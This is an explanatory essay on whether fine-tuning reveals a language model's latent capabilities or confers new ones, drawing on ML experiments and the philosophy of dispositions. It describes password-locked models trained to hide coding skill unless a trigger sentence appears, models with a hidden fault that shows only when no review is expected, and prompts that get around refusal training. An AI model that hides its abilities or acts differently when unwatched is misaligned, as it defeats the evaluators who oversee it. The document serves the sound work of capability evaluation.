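# Revealing or conferring: does fine-tuning uncover a capability an AI model already had, or give it a new one?

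## What is the difference between revealing a capability and conferring one?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Such models often fail at a task but succeed once somebody words the request better, includes a few worked examples, or trains the model a little further. The change may have revealed an ability the model already had, or conferred a new one. Researchers who test models for dangerous skills need to know which happened, and often they cannot tell from the test results.

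In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built a case in which they knew beforehand why each of two models wrote poor code. They trained Pythia-1B on a stronger model's solutions to about a tenth of their 3,837 programming problems, and it still wrote poor code. The stronger model, a Deepseek model about seven times the size, wrote good code, and they trained it to hide this. It learned to give good solutions when a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate Pythia's poor solutions otherwise. A tester who did not know the password would have judged the two models equally bad at programming.

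Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked model further, without the password, on small numbers of correct solutions from OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that require a long written answer, such as programming, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Pythia had improved much less after training on far more good answers, although the comparison is loose because they did not test both models with the same few examples. Recovery took more examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, where the locked model needed a few hundred.

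The scores before this last round of training could not distinguish the two models because a score records only the answers. Both models gave poor answers, Pythia because it could not produce better ones and the Deepseek model because its training had tied the good ones to a sentence that the tester did not type. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, state more generally that a model with a dormant capability and a model without it can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with training.

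Something similar happens in models that nobody has locked. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a test on identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do. On an ordinary test, the model got all the terms considered here wrong. When the experimenters sampled its answers with more randomness, it gave the right identifier at least once for 40 of the terms and never for 338 others. After they trained the model on different terms, it answered 5.8% of the untrained ones correctly, and these successes were concentrated among the 40. That group is small, but the ordinary test had not distinguished it from the other terms.

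### Models and how people change them

A model's output for a given text depends on its weights, also called parameters. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that the program uses to calculate output from input by multiplying and adding. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and runs the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the weights at each step to make the actual next piece of text a little more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question.

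A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of worked examples before the real question. Prompts change the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each input to reach an answer, but not its weights. Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing its activations directly while it runs.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights by continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) includes under this name, among other procedures, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow directions, and preference tuning, which rewards the outputs that people rank highly. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A very common alternative that takes fewer computing resources is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed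 and trains a small addition to them. For example, a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights has 16 million entries. An adapter of rank 16 learns two smaller grids, of 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, and adds their product to the original. The two grids have 128,000 entries in total, less than one per cent as many as the original.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already produces some good answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried it on a model locked to Pythia's level in mathematics, it worked badly because Pythia was so poor at mathematics that the locked model produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

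Who can do all this depends on access. A developer may keep the weights private, sell use of the model as a service, and decide what customers may change. If it publishes the weights instead, the model is said to have open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain it.

### Capability and performance

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a model's capability is a disposition, a property that consists in what its bearer would do in certain conditions. On their view, people who speak of a model's test score as its capability are mistaken about what kind of thing a capability is. The standard example of a disposition is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Breaking manifests the disposition, but a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. In the same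 way, a model's performance on a particular set of sums manifests its arithmetical capability, which covers all the sums the model would get right if asked.

A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence about whether a model has a capability than a wrong one. Leaving aside lucky guesses and test questions that leaked into the training data, a correct answer shows that the model can produce it. A wrong answer shows only that the model didn't produce a correct one under these conditions. It may still be able to under others, just as a glass that survives a tap with a spoon may break when hit harder.

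Voudouris and colleagues also argue that dispositions come in degrees. Fragility is measured by finding the force at which an object breaks. Similarly, they think arithmetical capability should be measured by making sums harder in a known way, such as adding digits or steps, and recording how the probability of a correct answer falls. They write this kind of probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is a behaviour, π is the features of the situation and θ is the properties of the system. A benchmark average loses this information because it combines results from many different situations. They distinguish capabilities, which vary with the demands of the task, from propensities, which vary with the incentives in the situation. For example, a model may be fully able to deceive but seldom do so.

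People roughly agree on what counts as a fair test of whether a glass is fragile, but not on what counts as a fair test of whether a language model has a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues offer an informal rule. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative range of inputs, and it *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French into English, asking the model to answer as a professional translator would is reasonable. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because the dictionary would supply the translations. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) is stricter about robustness, requiring above-baseline performance that survives small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting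 or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

Neither definition counts what a model can do only after fine-tuning, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs therefore misses capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. Suppose no prompt gets a model to solve a kind of problem, but training on one example does. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, the model lacked the capability before training. Donoway and colleagues would be inclined to call the capability latent, because so little training was enough. The two classifications assume the same facts about the model and differ only in which interventions they allow when looking for a capability. There is also a dispute over whether capabilities are intrinsic, meaning that an exact duplicate of the model would have them in any surroundings, or depend partly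 on things outside the model.

### Revealing, conferring and the ground between

Evaluators use "elicitation" broadly to mean any procedure meant to make a model show what it can do, whether by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or steering. A procedure reveals a capability if it makes the model show one it already had, and confers a capability if it gives the model one it lacked. Machine-learning papers usually call these "eliciting" and "teaching", which can be confusing because "elicitation" then names both the procedure and one of its two possible outcomes.

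Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each bring out old abilities or create new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that the first only brings out abilities and the second creates them. An improved score after training does not show which has occurred. The dictionary example raises the same problem for prompting. The paper proposes asking whether training makes behaviours already within the model's reach more reliable or extends what it can reach. This is a sensible test, but reach is hard to define. A language model gives nearly every string of text some probability, so somebody has to decide how improbable a correct answer must be before it counts as out of reach.

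One example can be enough to change a model's behaviour across a whole field. Donoway and colleagues explain this as selection among responses the model can already produce. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", each of which is correct under some reading of the request. If it can already produce all of these, it can learn from one worked example which kind is wanted, and then answer thousands of other sums in the same style, without having learned any arithmetic from the example. A model that cannot add gains far less from learning that the answer should be a number.

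*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. So few parameters could hardly store a complex new skill, but they could perhaps redirect the model to one that its other weights already encode, and this is how the paper explains the result.

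Most training probably falls somewhere between selecting a finished skill and building one from nothing. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Nothing from Something*. They trained small models, the largest about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on single-digit addition and subtraction, but withheld every problem that had zero as a term or as the answer. Some of the models had first learned English from web text with the mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals removed. None of the models could solve the problems with zero, whether or not they had learned English, although they had no such difficulty with other digits withheld in the same way. The models improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and those that knew English needed about half as many. By any ordinary standard, this training conferred the ability to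 calculate with zero, since no model had it before. But learning English had already given some models something other than arithmetic that helped them acquire it.

Researchers can also move a task along this scale on purpose, by changing how much of it a model still has to learn. Donoway and colleagues report that when they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in another notation, the amount of information it needed from the training data to master the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They measure this information in bits, as excess description length.

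If training continues long enough, it may become impossible to tell whether it revealed a capability or conferred one. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious risks, which appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to tell the models in a pair apart. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on open examples of the fault, the model that already had it picked it up faster in all five pairs. The gap closed when they trained too large a share of the parameters. Both models were capable of these behaviours, so the experiment bears more on propensities than on capabilities. But it suggests that the amount of training a model needs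 to show a behaviour is evidence of whether the behaviour was already there, even though both kinds of model show it after enough training.

The distinction between revealing and conferring is still useful without a sharp boundary, just as "fragile" is a useful label on a box of glasses even though there is no exact force at which a glass stops being fragile. But the question "was the capability already there?" will often have no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies how much training, and what kind, counts as revealing it.

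### Why people ask

The distinction matters partly because it affects what a failed test shows. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack in a test, the evaluator wants to know whether the model lacks the capability or the prompts failed to elicit it.

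Revealing and conferring can also differ in how much data and computing power they take. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability may take very little of either to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, whereas having to teach a model a new capability presents a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count* concludes that a model with a latent dangerous capability poses a very different risk from one without it.

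People also ask this question to work out who is responsible for harm. If someone fine-tunes an open-weight model and then does harm with it, the developer may have released a model that already had the dangerous capability, or the person who fine-tuned it may have added that capability to a harmless model.

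## Do capabilities belong to the weights alone?

Whether publishing a model's weights releases a dangerous capability depends partly on whether weights can have a capability by themselves. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of its surroundings, and extrinsic otherwise. A glass's shape and mass are intrinsic, but being the tallest glass on the shelf is extrinsic, because it depends on the other glasses. Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic, and the same disagreement applies to capabilities.

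### The duplicate test

Philosophers test whether a property is intrinsic by imagining an exact duplicate of its bearer in different surroundings. If the duplicate must have the property too, the property is intrinsic. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, holds that dispositions pass this test, provided the same laws of nature govern the original and the duplicate.

He defends this with a story about a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass unchanged but watches it. If anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it being fragile, so it would survive a blow that would break any other glass from the same production line. Lewis concludes that the glass is still fragile, because it is a duplicate of the others, and that it owes its safety to a disposition of the sorcerer. He calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as somebody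 tested it.

The story counts against the simple definition of a fragile thing as one that would break if struck. Lewis instead proposes that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response, provided the thing kept the property for long enough. He calls this property the causal basis of the disposition. The basis of a glass's fragility is presumably the way its molecules hold together. A language model's basis for doing arithmetic is its weights and its architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights.

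Lewis imagines exact duplicates, and anyone can make one of a language model by copying a file. Suppose one copy runs with a search engine and can answer questions about this morning's news, while the other runs without one and can't. On Lewis's principle, the two copies have the same dispositions, so the capability to report the news belongs to the model and the search engine together. Lewis gives a similar example about a man named Willie, who is a weakling and a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt by his very big brother, who is neither. Lewis thinks it would be wrong to say that Willie himself is disposed to hurt people.

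The system around a model can also hide a capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a filter that stops every harmful output before it reaches the user. They say the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability as deployed. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a fragile glass inside a protective box. A tester has to decide whether to test the glass alone or the glass and box together. Voudouris and colleagues also point out that a hard enough shake can still break the glass in its box.

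### A key and a changed lock

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. As Park (2017) reports her argument in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, a property is probably a disposition if it has a characteristic manifestation, certain circumstances typically trigger that manifestation, a statement about what would happen in those circumstances is typically true of the things that have the property, and people name it with a phrase such as "the disposition to break". A key's power to open a particular front door meets these conditions. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power even though the key itself is unchanged. McKitrick makes the same point about a city that loses its vulnerability to bombers when somebody builds a perfect air defence system outside it.

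Park, who sides with Lewis, replies that the key never loses its disposition. If somebody put the old lock back, the key would still open the door because of its shape and solidity, which are intrinsic. The city likewise stays vulnerable, since bombs would destroy it if the defences were gone. Park adds that an extrinsic disposition could not explain anything the key does, because gaining or losing one makes no difference to the key itself.

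If this reply were right, keys would have too many powers. A key that has never fitted the front door would also open it if somebody installed a matching lock, but nobody would say that the key has the power to open that door. Park can exclude this key only by specifying which lock he means. Once he does, he and McKitrick seem to have little left to disagree about. The power to open locks of a certain shape is intrinsic, as Park says, and the power to open whatever lock is on the front door today is extrinsic, as McKitrick says.

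Whether a model's capability is intrinsic can likewise depend on how the capability is described. If a model can find a certain type of error in code and use it to break into systems, every copy of the model has this capability. But the capability to break into one specific bank is extrinsic, because the bank's engineers can remove it by correcting their code. A test against a live target therefore measures the target as well as the model. Voudouris and colleagues propose describing cyberattack tasks by features such as the specialised knowledge required and the complexity of the chain of weaknesses an attacker must exploit. A capability described this way is much closer to being a property of the model alone.

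### Prompts change the situation and fine-tuning changes the model

Voudouris and colleagues define a disposition as a "stable, intrinsic feature of a system". They cite McKitrick's paper in support, although she argues that not all dispositions are intrinsic. They say a tester should measure a capability by varying only the situation, π in p(v | π, θ), while keeping the system's properties, θ, fixed.

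Suppose a model with properties θ₀ fails to translate a sentence when given an ordinary prompt, π₀. Rewriting the prompt changes the relevant probability to p(v | π₁, θ₀), which still describes the original model, so a correct translation is direct evidence about that model. Fine-tuning the model instead changes the probability to p(v | π₀, θ₁), which describes a different system given the original prompt. A correct translation is then direct evidence only about the fine-tuned model, and drawing a conclusion about the original model requires a further argument.

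Harding and Sharadin hold that the models before and after fine-tuning are two different models, because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. On this view, a capability that appears after fine-tuning belongs to a different model from the one that failed before fine-tuning.

The argument assumes that the weights are part of the system and the prompt is part of the situation. Harding and Sharadin draw the same line because they identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would come next. Holding a conversation with the model also requires a tokenizer, which cuts the user's text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Commercial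 products may add hidden instructions, filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin count all of these additional parts, along with the prompt, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where somebody is examining a vase.

They base this on a "fixed point" rule. To the extent that testers keep a feature the same in every test of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model, and whatever testers vary is a background condition. Researchers constantly vary prompts and sampling procedures, and occasionally the tokenizer. Harding and Sharadin mention work in which changing the tokenizer significantly improved models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles. The parameters and the architecture stay the same throughout, so they make up the model.

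Harding and Sharadin regard this boundary as largely a convention, which people should choose for its usefulness. Testers could reasonably draw it in different places. A company that always runs its chatbot with the same hidden instructions may count them as part of the product, while a researcher who downloads the weights and writes new instructions will not. A low-rank adapter can be a separate file that the tester switches on and off. Even adding a steering vector amounts to changing a bias term, which is one of the model's parameters, if the tester adds the same vector every time.

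The rule becomes awkward if a tester fine-tunes the same model on a different dataset before each test. The tester then keeps only the starting weights fixed, so one could argue that these are the model and that fine-tuning is a background condition, like a prompt. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result by counting each fine-tuned model as new, but if the boundary is a convention, they cannot say that the other choice is simply mistaken. A better objection is that treating fine-tuning as a background condition would make the idea of a capability nearly useless, since enough training might give almost any network almost any capability.

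### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin roughly define a capability this way: a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in a similar way since the early twentieth century. Because a model may have no intentions, Harding and Sharadin say that it tries to do a task when its output is best explained as directed at that task. More precisely, then, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever it tries. Without the condition about trying, a model could qualify by getting the right answers by accident.

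They suggest a test for whether a model is trying to do a task, and illustrate it with addition. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is trying to add, the answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of" the numbers instead. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still correct but does not change with the numbers, so it is not an attempt at addition. The tester discards such outputs and counts how often the model succeeds in the rest. If few outputs remain, the result is weak evidence.

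This helps explain why different prompts improve results for different reasons. According to Harding and Sharadin, worked examples in a prompt can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to write out its reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They think preference tuning mostly affects whether the model tries. A model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech rarely attempts to write it, but it would still succeed if it tried. They point out that this training changes the model little compared with pretraining, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that some prompts get around it. These points applied to the preference tuning of the early 2020s and would apply less to much longer reinforcement learning.

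Under this definition, the password-locked model that Greenblatt and colleagues built had the capability to program all along, because it tried and succeeded whenever the prompt included the password. But without the password, the test for trying might not reveal this capability. The locked model's poor solutions presumably varied with the programming problem, so they could pass for real attempts. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour may not settle what a model's output is directed at, and that researchers may also have to examine the model's internal computation.

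The definition also has trouble with a model that training has made so reluctant that no prompt gets it to try. Most people would say the model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin consider also requiring that the attempt be practically available to the model. For a model that produces only text, they would measure this by the probability it gives to outputs that count as attempts. There would then be no sharp point at which the model lost the capability.

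Lewis's sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas whatever makes a trained model refuse is inside its weights. Many philosophers think this difference matters. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) describes the usual view that an object lacks the disposition to give a response if something intrinsic to the object would prevent that response. The article defends the opposite view, that an object can have a disposition and also contain what blocks it. Lewis allows for something similar. He thinks a glass could be disposed to break when struck and also disposed not to, because it has one property that would cause breaking and another that would remove the first before the glass broke.

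On the usual view, the locked model is disposed to write good code when it gets the password, but not when somebody simply asks. On the opposite view, it has both dispositions, but something in its weights blocks the second. The two sides could agree about every output the model would produce. The outputs may be clearer to describe using Kasirzadeh and McGeer's distinction, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, between the strength of a disposition and its robustness. Strength is how probable the behaviour is in suitable conditions, and robustness is how wide the range of suitable conditions is. A dog that always sits for its owner and ignores everybody else has a strong but not robust disposition to sit on command. The locked model's capability to program is strong but hardly robust, because it depends on one exact sentence.

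### When the test supplies the capability

Lewis also describes the reverse of the sorcerer's glass, a tough glass that would turn fragile the moment something struck it. This glass would break if struck, but until then it is not fragile. Lewis calls this a finkish lack of a disposition.

Fine-tuning a model to test for a capability can give it that capability. Suppose a tester trains a model on a thousand French sentences with their translations and finds that it now translates well. Even before the training, it was true that the model would translate well if tested this way. But the model may still have lacked the capability then, because the training may have supplied it.

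Lewis then considers a glass that already has one of two properties that together would make it fragile, and that would gain the other if something struck it. The property it already has would be part of the cause of its breaking. He still says the glass was not fragile before the blow, and he words his definition to get this result by requiring the causal basis to be everything that the thing itself contributes. The small models that Zeng, Griffiths and Lake trained on English are much like this glass. Learning English had given them something that helped them learn to calculate with zero, but they could not do it without examples. By Lewis's standard they lacked the capability, as does any model that needs even a slight change to its weights when no prompt would have worked instead. Many researchers would find this standard too strict.

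Success after fine-tuning can also mislead when the original model did have the capability. Lewis describes a glass that is fragile for one reason but, when struck, immediately becomes fragile for a different reason. The glass breaks, but not because of its original fragility. Similarly, long fine-tuning might overwrite a model's existing method of translating French and build another. A tester who then concluded that the original model could translate would be right only by luck, because the success came from the new method.

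Fine-tuning can still provide evidence about the original model. Harding and Sharadin say that if a model learns to do something with very little computation compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computation needed might measure how hard a capability is to elicit. The measure is imperfect because simple new skills can also take little computation to learn. For example, if somebody invents a code in which every letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, a model may learn it from a few examples whether or not it had seen the code before.

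### Speaking French, forgetting it and learning it

On a strict reading of Lewis, a model that needs one training example and a model that needs a million both lack the capability. We can accept this and still describe how they differ by using second-order dispositions, which are dispositions to acquire other dispositions. Neither unmagnetised iron nor wood attracts nails, but the iron can be magnetised, so it has a second-order disposition. Weights that cannot do a task but could be trained to do it have one too.

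The idea goes back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his word *dunamis* among the names for dispositions, along with "ability", "capability" and "potentiality". In *De Anima*, he distinguishes between a person who can know grammar only in the sense that human beings are able to learn it and a person who has learned it and can use it at will. The contemporary philosopher Barbara Vetter calls a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality an iterated potentiality.

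Consider three people in an office where everybody speaks English. Anna also speaks French and would answer a question asked in French. Ben spoke French as a child but has forgotten it and would no longer understand the question, though two weeks in Lyon would bring his French back. Clara has never learned any French and would need two years of lessons.

Anna has the capability to speak French even while she is speaking English. Ben and Clara lack it, but both have a second-order disposition to acquire it. Ben needs less help than Clara because his brain has kept much of his French in some form, and the fortnight in Lyon would make it usable again. Clara would have to get nearly all of hers from her teachers.

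There could be three language models to match:

| | Asked in French now | What it would take | Matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Answers | Nothing more than the question | Its weights already produce good French when the prompt is right |
| Ben | Cannot answer | Two weeks in Lyon | It learned French in pretraining, but later training left no prompt that brings it out, and a few examples restore it |
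| Clara | Cannot answer | Two years of lessons | Its pretraining data contained no French, and it needs a large French dataset |

On this account, training confers the capability on Ben's model, because the model did not strictly have it before. Yet most people would say that the French was still in there. The notion of a second-order disposition cannot settle whether they are right, because it applies equally to Clara's model. But it does make the question one of degree, since the less training a model needs to acquire a capability, the stronger its second-order disposition. Anyone who wants to call French latent in Ben's model and absent from Clara's has to choose a cutoff on that scale.

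The scale can have further steps. For example, before Donoway and colleagues taught their model a related skill, the model was disposed to learn that skill, which would make the target task easier to learn.

People and models forget for different reasons. Kasirzadeh and McGeer observe that human abilities such as speaking a second language fade without practice. Stored weights do not fade, so a model in Ben's position must have been trained further, and a copy made before that training would still speak French. Kasirzadeh and McGeer accept that an exact physical duplicate of a skilled creature would have the same skills without ever having practised. It follows that Ben's childhood matters only through the traces it has left in his brain. If later training removed every trace of French from a model's weights, the model would be no closer to speaking French than if it had never learned any.

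Clara is the same person after two years of lessons, and the iron is the same piece of iron after somebody magnetises it. But if a model is its parameters and architecture, as Harding and Sharadin propose, fine-tuning replaces it with a different model, so the original can never acquire a capability this way. Its weights are only disposed to serve as the starting point for another model that has the capability. One could instead say that the model is whatever lasts through training, but then one could no longer identify it with a particular set of weights.

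### Is trainability intrinsic?

The second-order disposition is extrinsic only if two duplicates could differ in whether they have it. Training a model takes a dataset, hardware, an optimiser (the procedure that works out how to adjust the weights) and somebody to run it, but needing these things does not by itself make the disposition extrinsic. A glass also needs something to strike it before it breaks, and Lewis still counts its fragility as intrinsic.

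Let T(θ, D) be the system produced by applying training procedure T, with dataset D, to a model with weights θ. The original weights have the second-order disposition, relative to T and D, if p(v | π, T(θ, D)) is high for suitable prompts π. Two copies of the weights trained with the same procedure, data and random choices will end up the same, apart from small rounding differences. The copies therefore share this disposition wherever they are, so it is intrinsic, like the key's power to open locks of a certain shape.

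Lewis's definition raises a difficulty for full fine-tuning, because it requires the causal basis to last until it has helped produce the response. Full fine-tuning changes the weights from the first step, so the exact starting weights cannot be the basis. The basis would have to be something less specific that survives the changes, perhaps the way the model represents the meanings of words. The difficulty does not arise with a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

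A French dataset also supplies the French itself, whereas a hammer supplies only force. Lewis's definition places no limit on how much the stimulus contributes, as long as the causal basis includes everything that the thing itself contributes. Even a suitable network with random weights, which is where pretraining begins, has an intrinsic disposition to acquire French from enough French text. Knowing that a model's trainability is intrinsic therefore tells us very little about how much of the capability its weights already held.

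People who worry about open weights are usually concerned with what others could train a model to do with the means they actually have. This capability is extrinsic, like the key's power to open whatever lock is on the door today. Suppose nobody can train an open-weight model to do a dangerous task because nobody has collected the right data. If somebody publishes that data tomorrow, many people will be able to train the model to do it, although its weights won't have changed. Even a developer that examined the weights perfectly before release could not tell from them alone what people would later be able to train the model to do, because that depends partly on the datasets, training methods and hardware that become available afterwards.

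## If fine-tuning counts as elicitation, does every network have every capability?

Harding and Sharadin start from what they call the orthodox analysis of capabilities, which they think machine-learning researchers generally use. On this analysis, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. So a model that fails when simply asked a question, but succeeds after a few worked examples, has the capability.

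Evaluators also fine-tune models to find out what they can do. If fine-tuning counts as elicitation in the same way as prompting, the orthodox analysis leads to an absurd conclusion:

1. A model can do a task if some method of elicitation makes it do the task reliably.
2. Fine-tuning is a method of elicitation.
3. With enough training data, fine-tuning can make any sufficiently large network do the task reliably.
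4. Therefore, every sufficiently large network can do the task.

If this is right, a network with random weights can already translate French and write programs. A report that a model can help with cyberattacks would be useless, because the same would be true of every other large network.

Premise 3 has exceptions. Training cannot make a network predict fair coin tosses, and it can fail even when a task is learnable. But the premise holds for every capability that existing language models learned in pretraining, because pretraining began with random weights.

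### Luck and copied answers

Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis for a different reason, which is that a model can succeed by coincidence. They imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce the right answer to any question. If its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. (A milder form of this problem arises when testers sample a model many times and count a question as solved if any answer is right.) Requiring reliable success excludes nearly all such luck, but UNIFORM could still, by extremely unlikely chance, answer correctly again and again. Harding and Sharadin exclude this too, by requiring that the model be trying to do the task.

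This also deals with prompts that contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin count any rule that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy, so a tester could work out the prime factors of every number herself and put them in the prompt. She might write, "The prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. What are the prime factors of 8,051?" Most language models would get this right, and the orthodox analysis would credit them with the ability to factorise. But if she changed 97 to 89 in the first sentence, a model that was copying would answer 83 and 89, even though the number was still 8,051.

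Fine-tuning can also produce coincidental success, for example if somebody trains a model on the exact test questions and it memorises the answers. But most successful fine-tuning is not coincidental. Suppose a network behaves exactly like UNIFORM because all its last-layer weights are zero, and somebody trains it until it can add. Its answers now depend on the numbers and not the wording, so it counts as trying to add, and it succeeds. Ruling out coincidences therefore does not block the argument. Harding and Sharadin avoid the conclusion only by regarding the trained network as a new model, which amounts to rejecting premise 2.

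### Abilities found in random networks

Some researchers have produced good results from random networks without changing most, or even any, of the weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave every weight in a random image-recognition network a score. They kept the weights with the highest scores in each layer and set the rest to zero. Training adjusted the scores but never the weights, so it only chose which part of the network to use.

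They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A network called Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of the test photographs correctly when they kept only 30% of its weights, or 20.6 million. After ordinary training, ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, reached the same accuracy, and the full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain why good subnetworks should exist. If a network has S subnetworks, and each has probability q of performing well by chance, the probability that none performs well is roughly (1 − q)^S. However small q is, this approaches zero as the network grows, because S grows extremely fast. In smaller experiments, they got the best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most subnetworks to choose from.

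This result doesn't show that the random network could recognise photographs all along. Somebody with a long enough page of random letters can cross out letters until a sonnet remains, but we wouldn't say that the page could write poetry, because the sonnet comes from the choice of which letters to cross out. Training used a huge number of labelled photographs to choose which of the network's roughly 69 million weights to remove.

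The method also works for language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by applying different masks to a single set of random weights. It scored 29.45 on the standard IWSLT14 test using BLEU, which measures how closely translations match human ones. When they added a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score. Some of that performance therefore came from earlier training on language.

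Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, come closest to accepting the absurd conclusion that every network has every capability, at least for simple tasks. They froze the middle layers of small transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the layers that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. The widest networks scored 100% on four tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, adding whole numbers modulo 199 (where 150 + 100 wraps around to 51), looking up a value in a long list, and checking whether brackets balance. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers could already do these calculations and that training only had to find a suitable encoding for the inputs and outputs.

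However, the encoding itself may perform much of the computation. In the modular addition task, training arranged the numbers in a circle, and adding modulo 199 is the same as moving round a circle with 199 positions. A network that receives its inputs in this form has much less left to calculate.

Random layers also made some tasks much harder. When Zhong and Andreas had networks memorise arbitrary pairings between numbers, fully trained networks learned 80.5% of the pairings, while those with random middle layers learned only 4.5%. So one can accept that a random network can add without accepting that it can do everything.

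### The rock that runs every program

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts a similar problem that the philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised against simple theories of what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Suppose a program goes through three states, A, B and C. A rock warming in the sun also goes through a series of states, so anybody can label its state at noon A, at one o'clock B and at two o'clock C. If matching labels are all it takes, the rock is running the program, and with other labels it is running any other three-step program.

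A causal test is stricter, but still not enough for neural networks. It requires that if somebody interfered with the rock, its next state would match what the program would have done after the same interference. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match a network's internal states to any algorithm, even under this test. The paper also reports near-perfect mappings for language models with random weights, on a task about identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, removes the problem, but researchers then have to assume that networks store information linearly.

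The labels supply the rock's computation, and the training data supply much of a random network's capability. We can avoid concluding that the rock runs every program, or that the network has every capability, by limiting what somebody may add from outside. But nobody can use the rock as a calculator, because they would have to run the program themselves to know how to label its states. A network that has learned to add can give answers that its trainer never worked out, so after training it has a real ability, and the dispute is only about whether it had this ability before.

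### Refusing to count changes to the weights

One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject premise 2 and count only what a model does with its existing weights. This correctly implies that an untrained network that becomes a good translator after reading millions of sentences lacked the capability at first, since no ordinary prompt would have made it translate.

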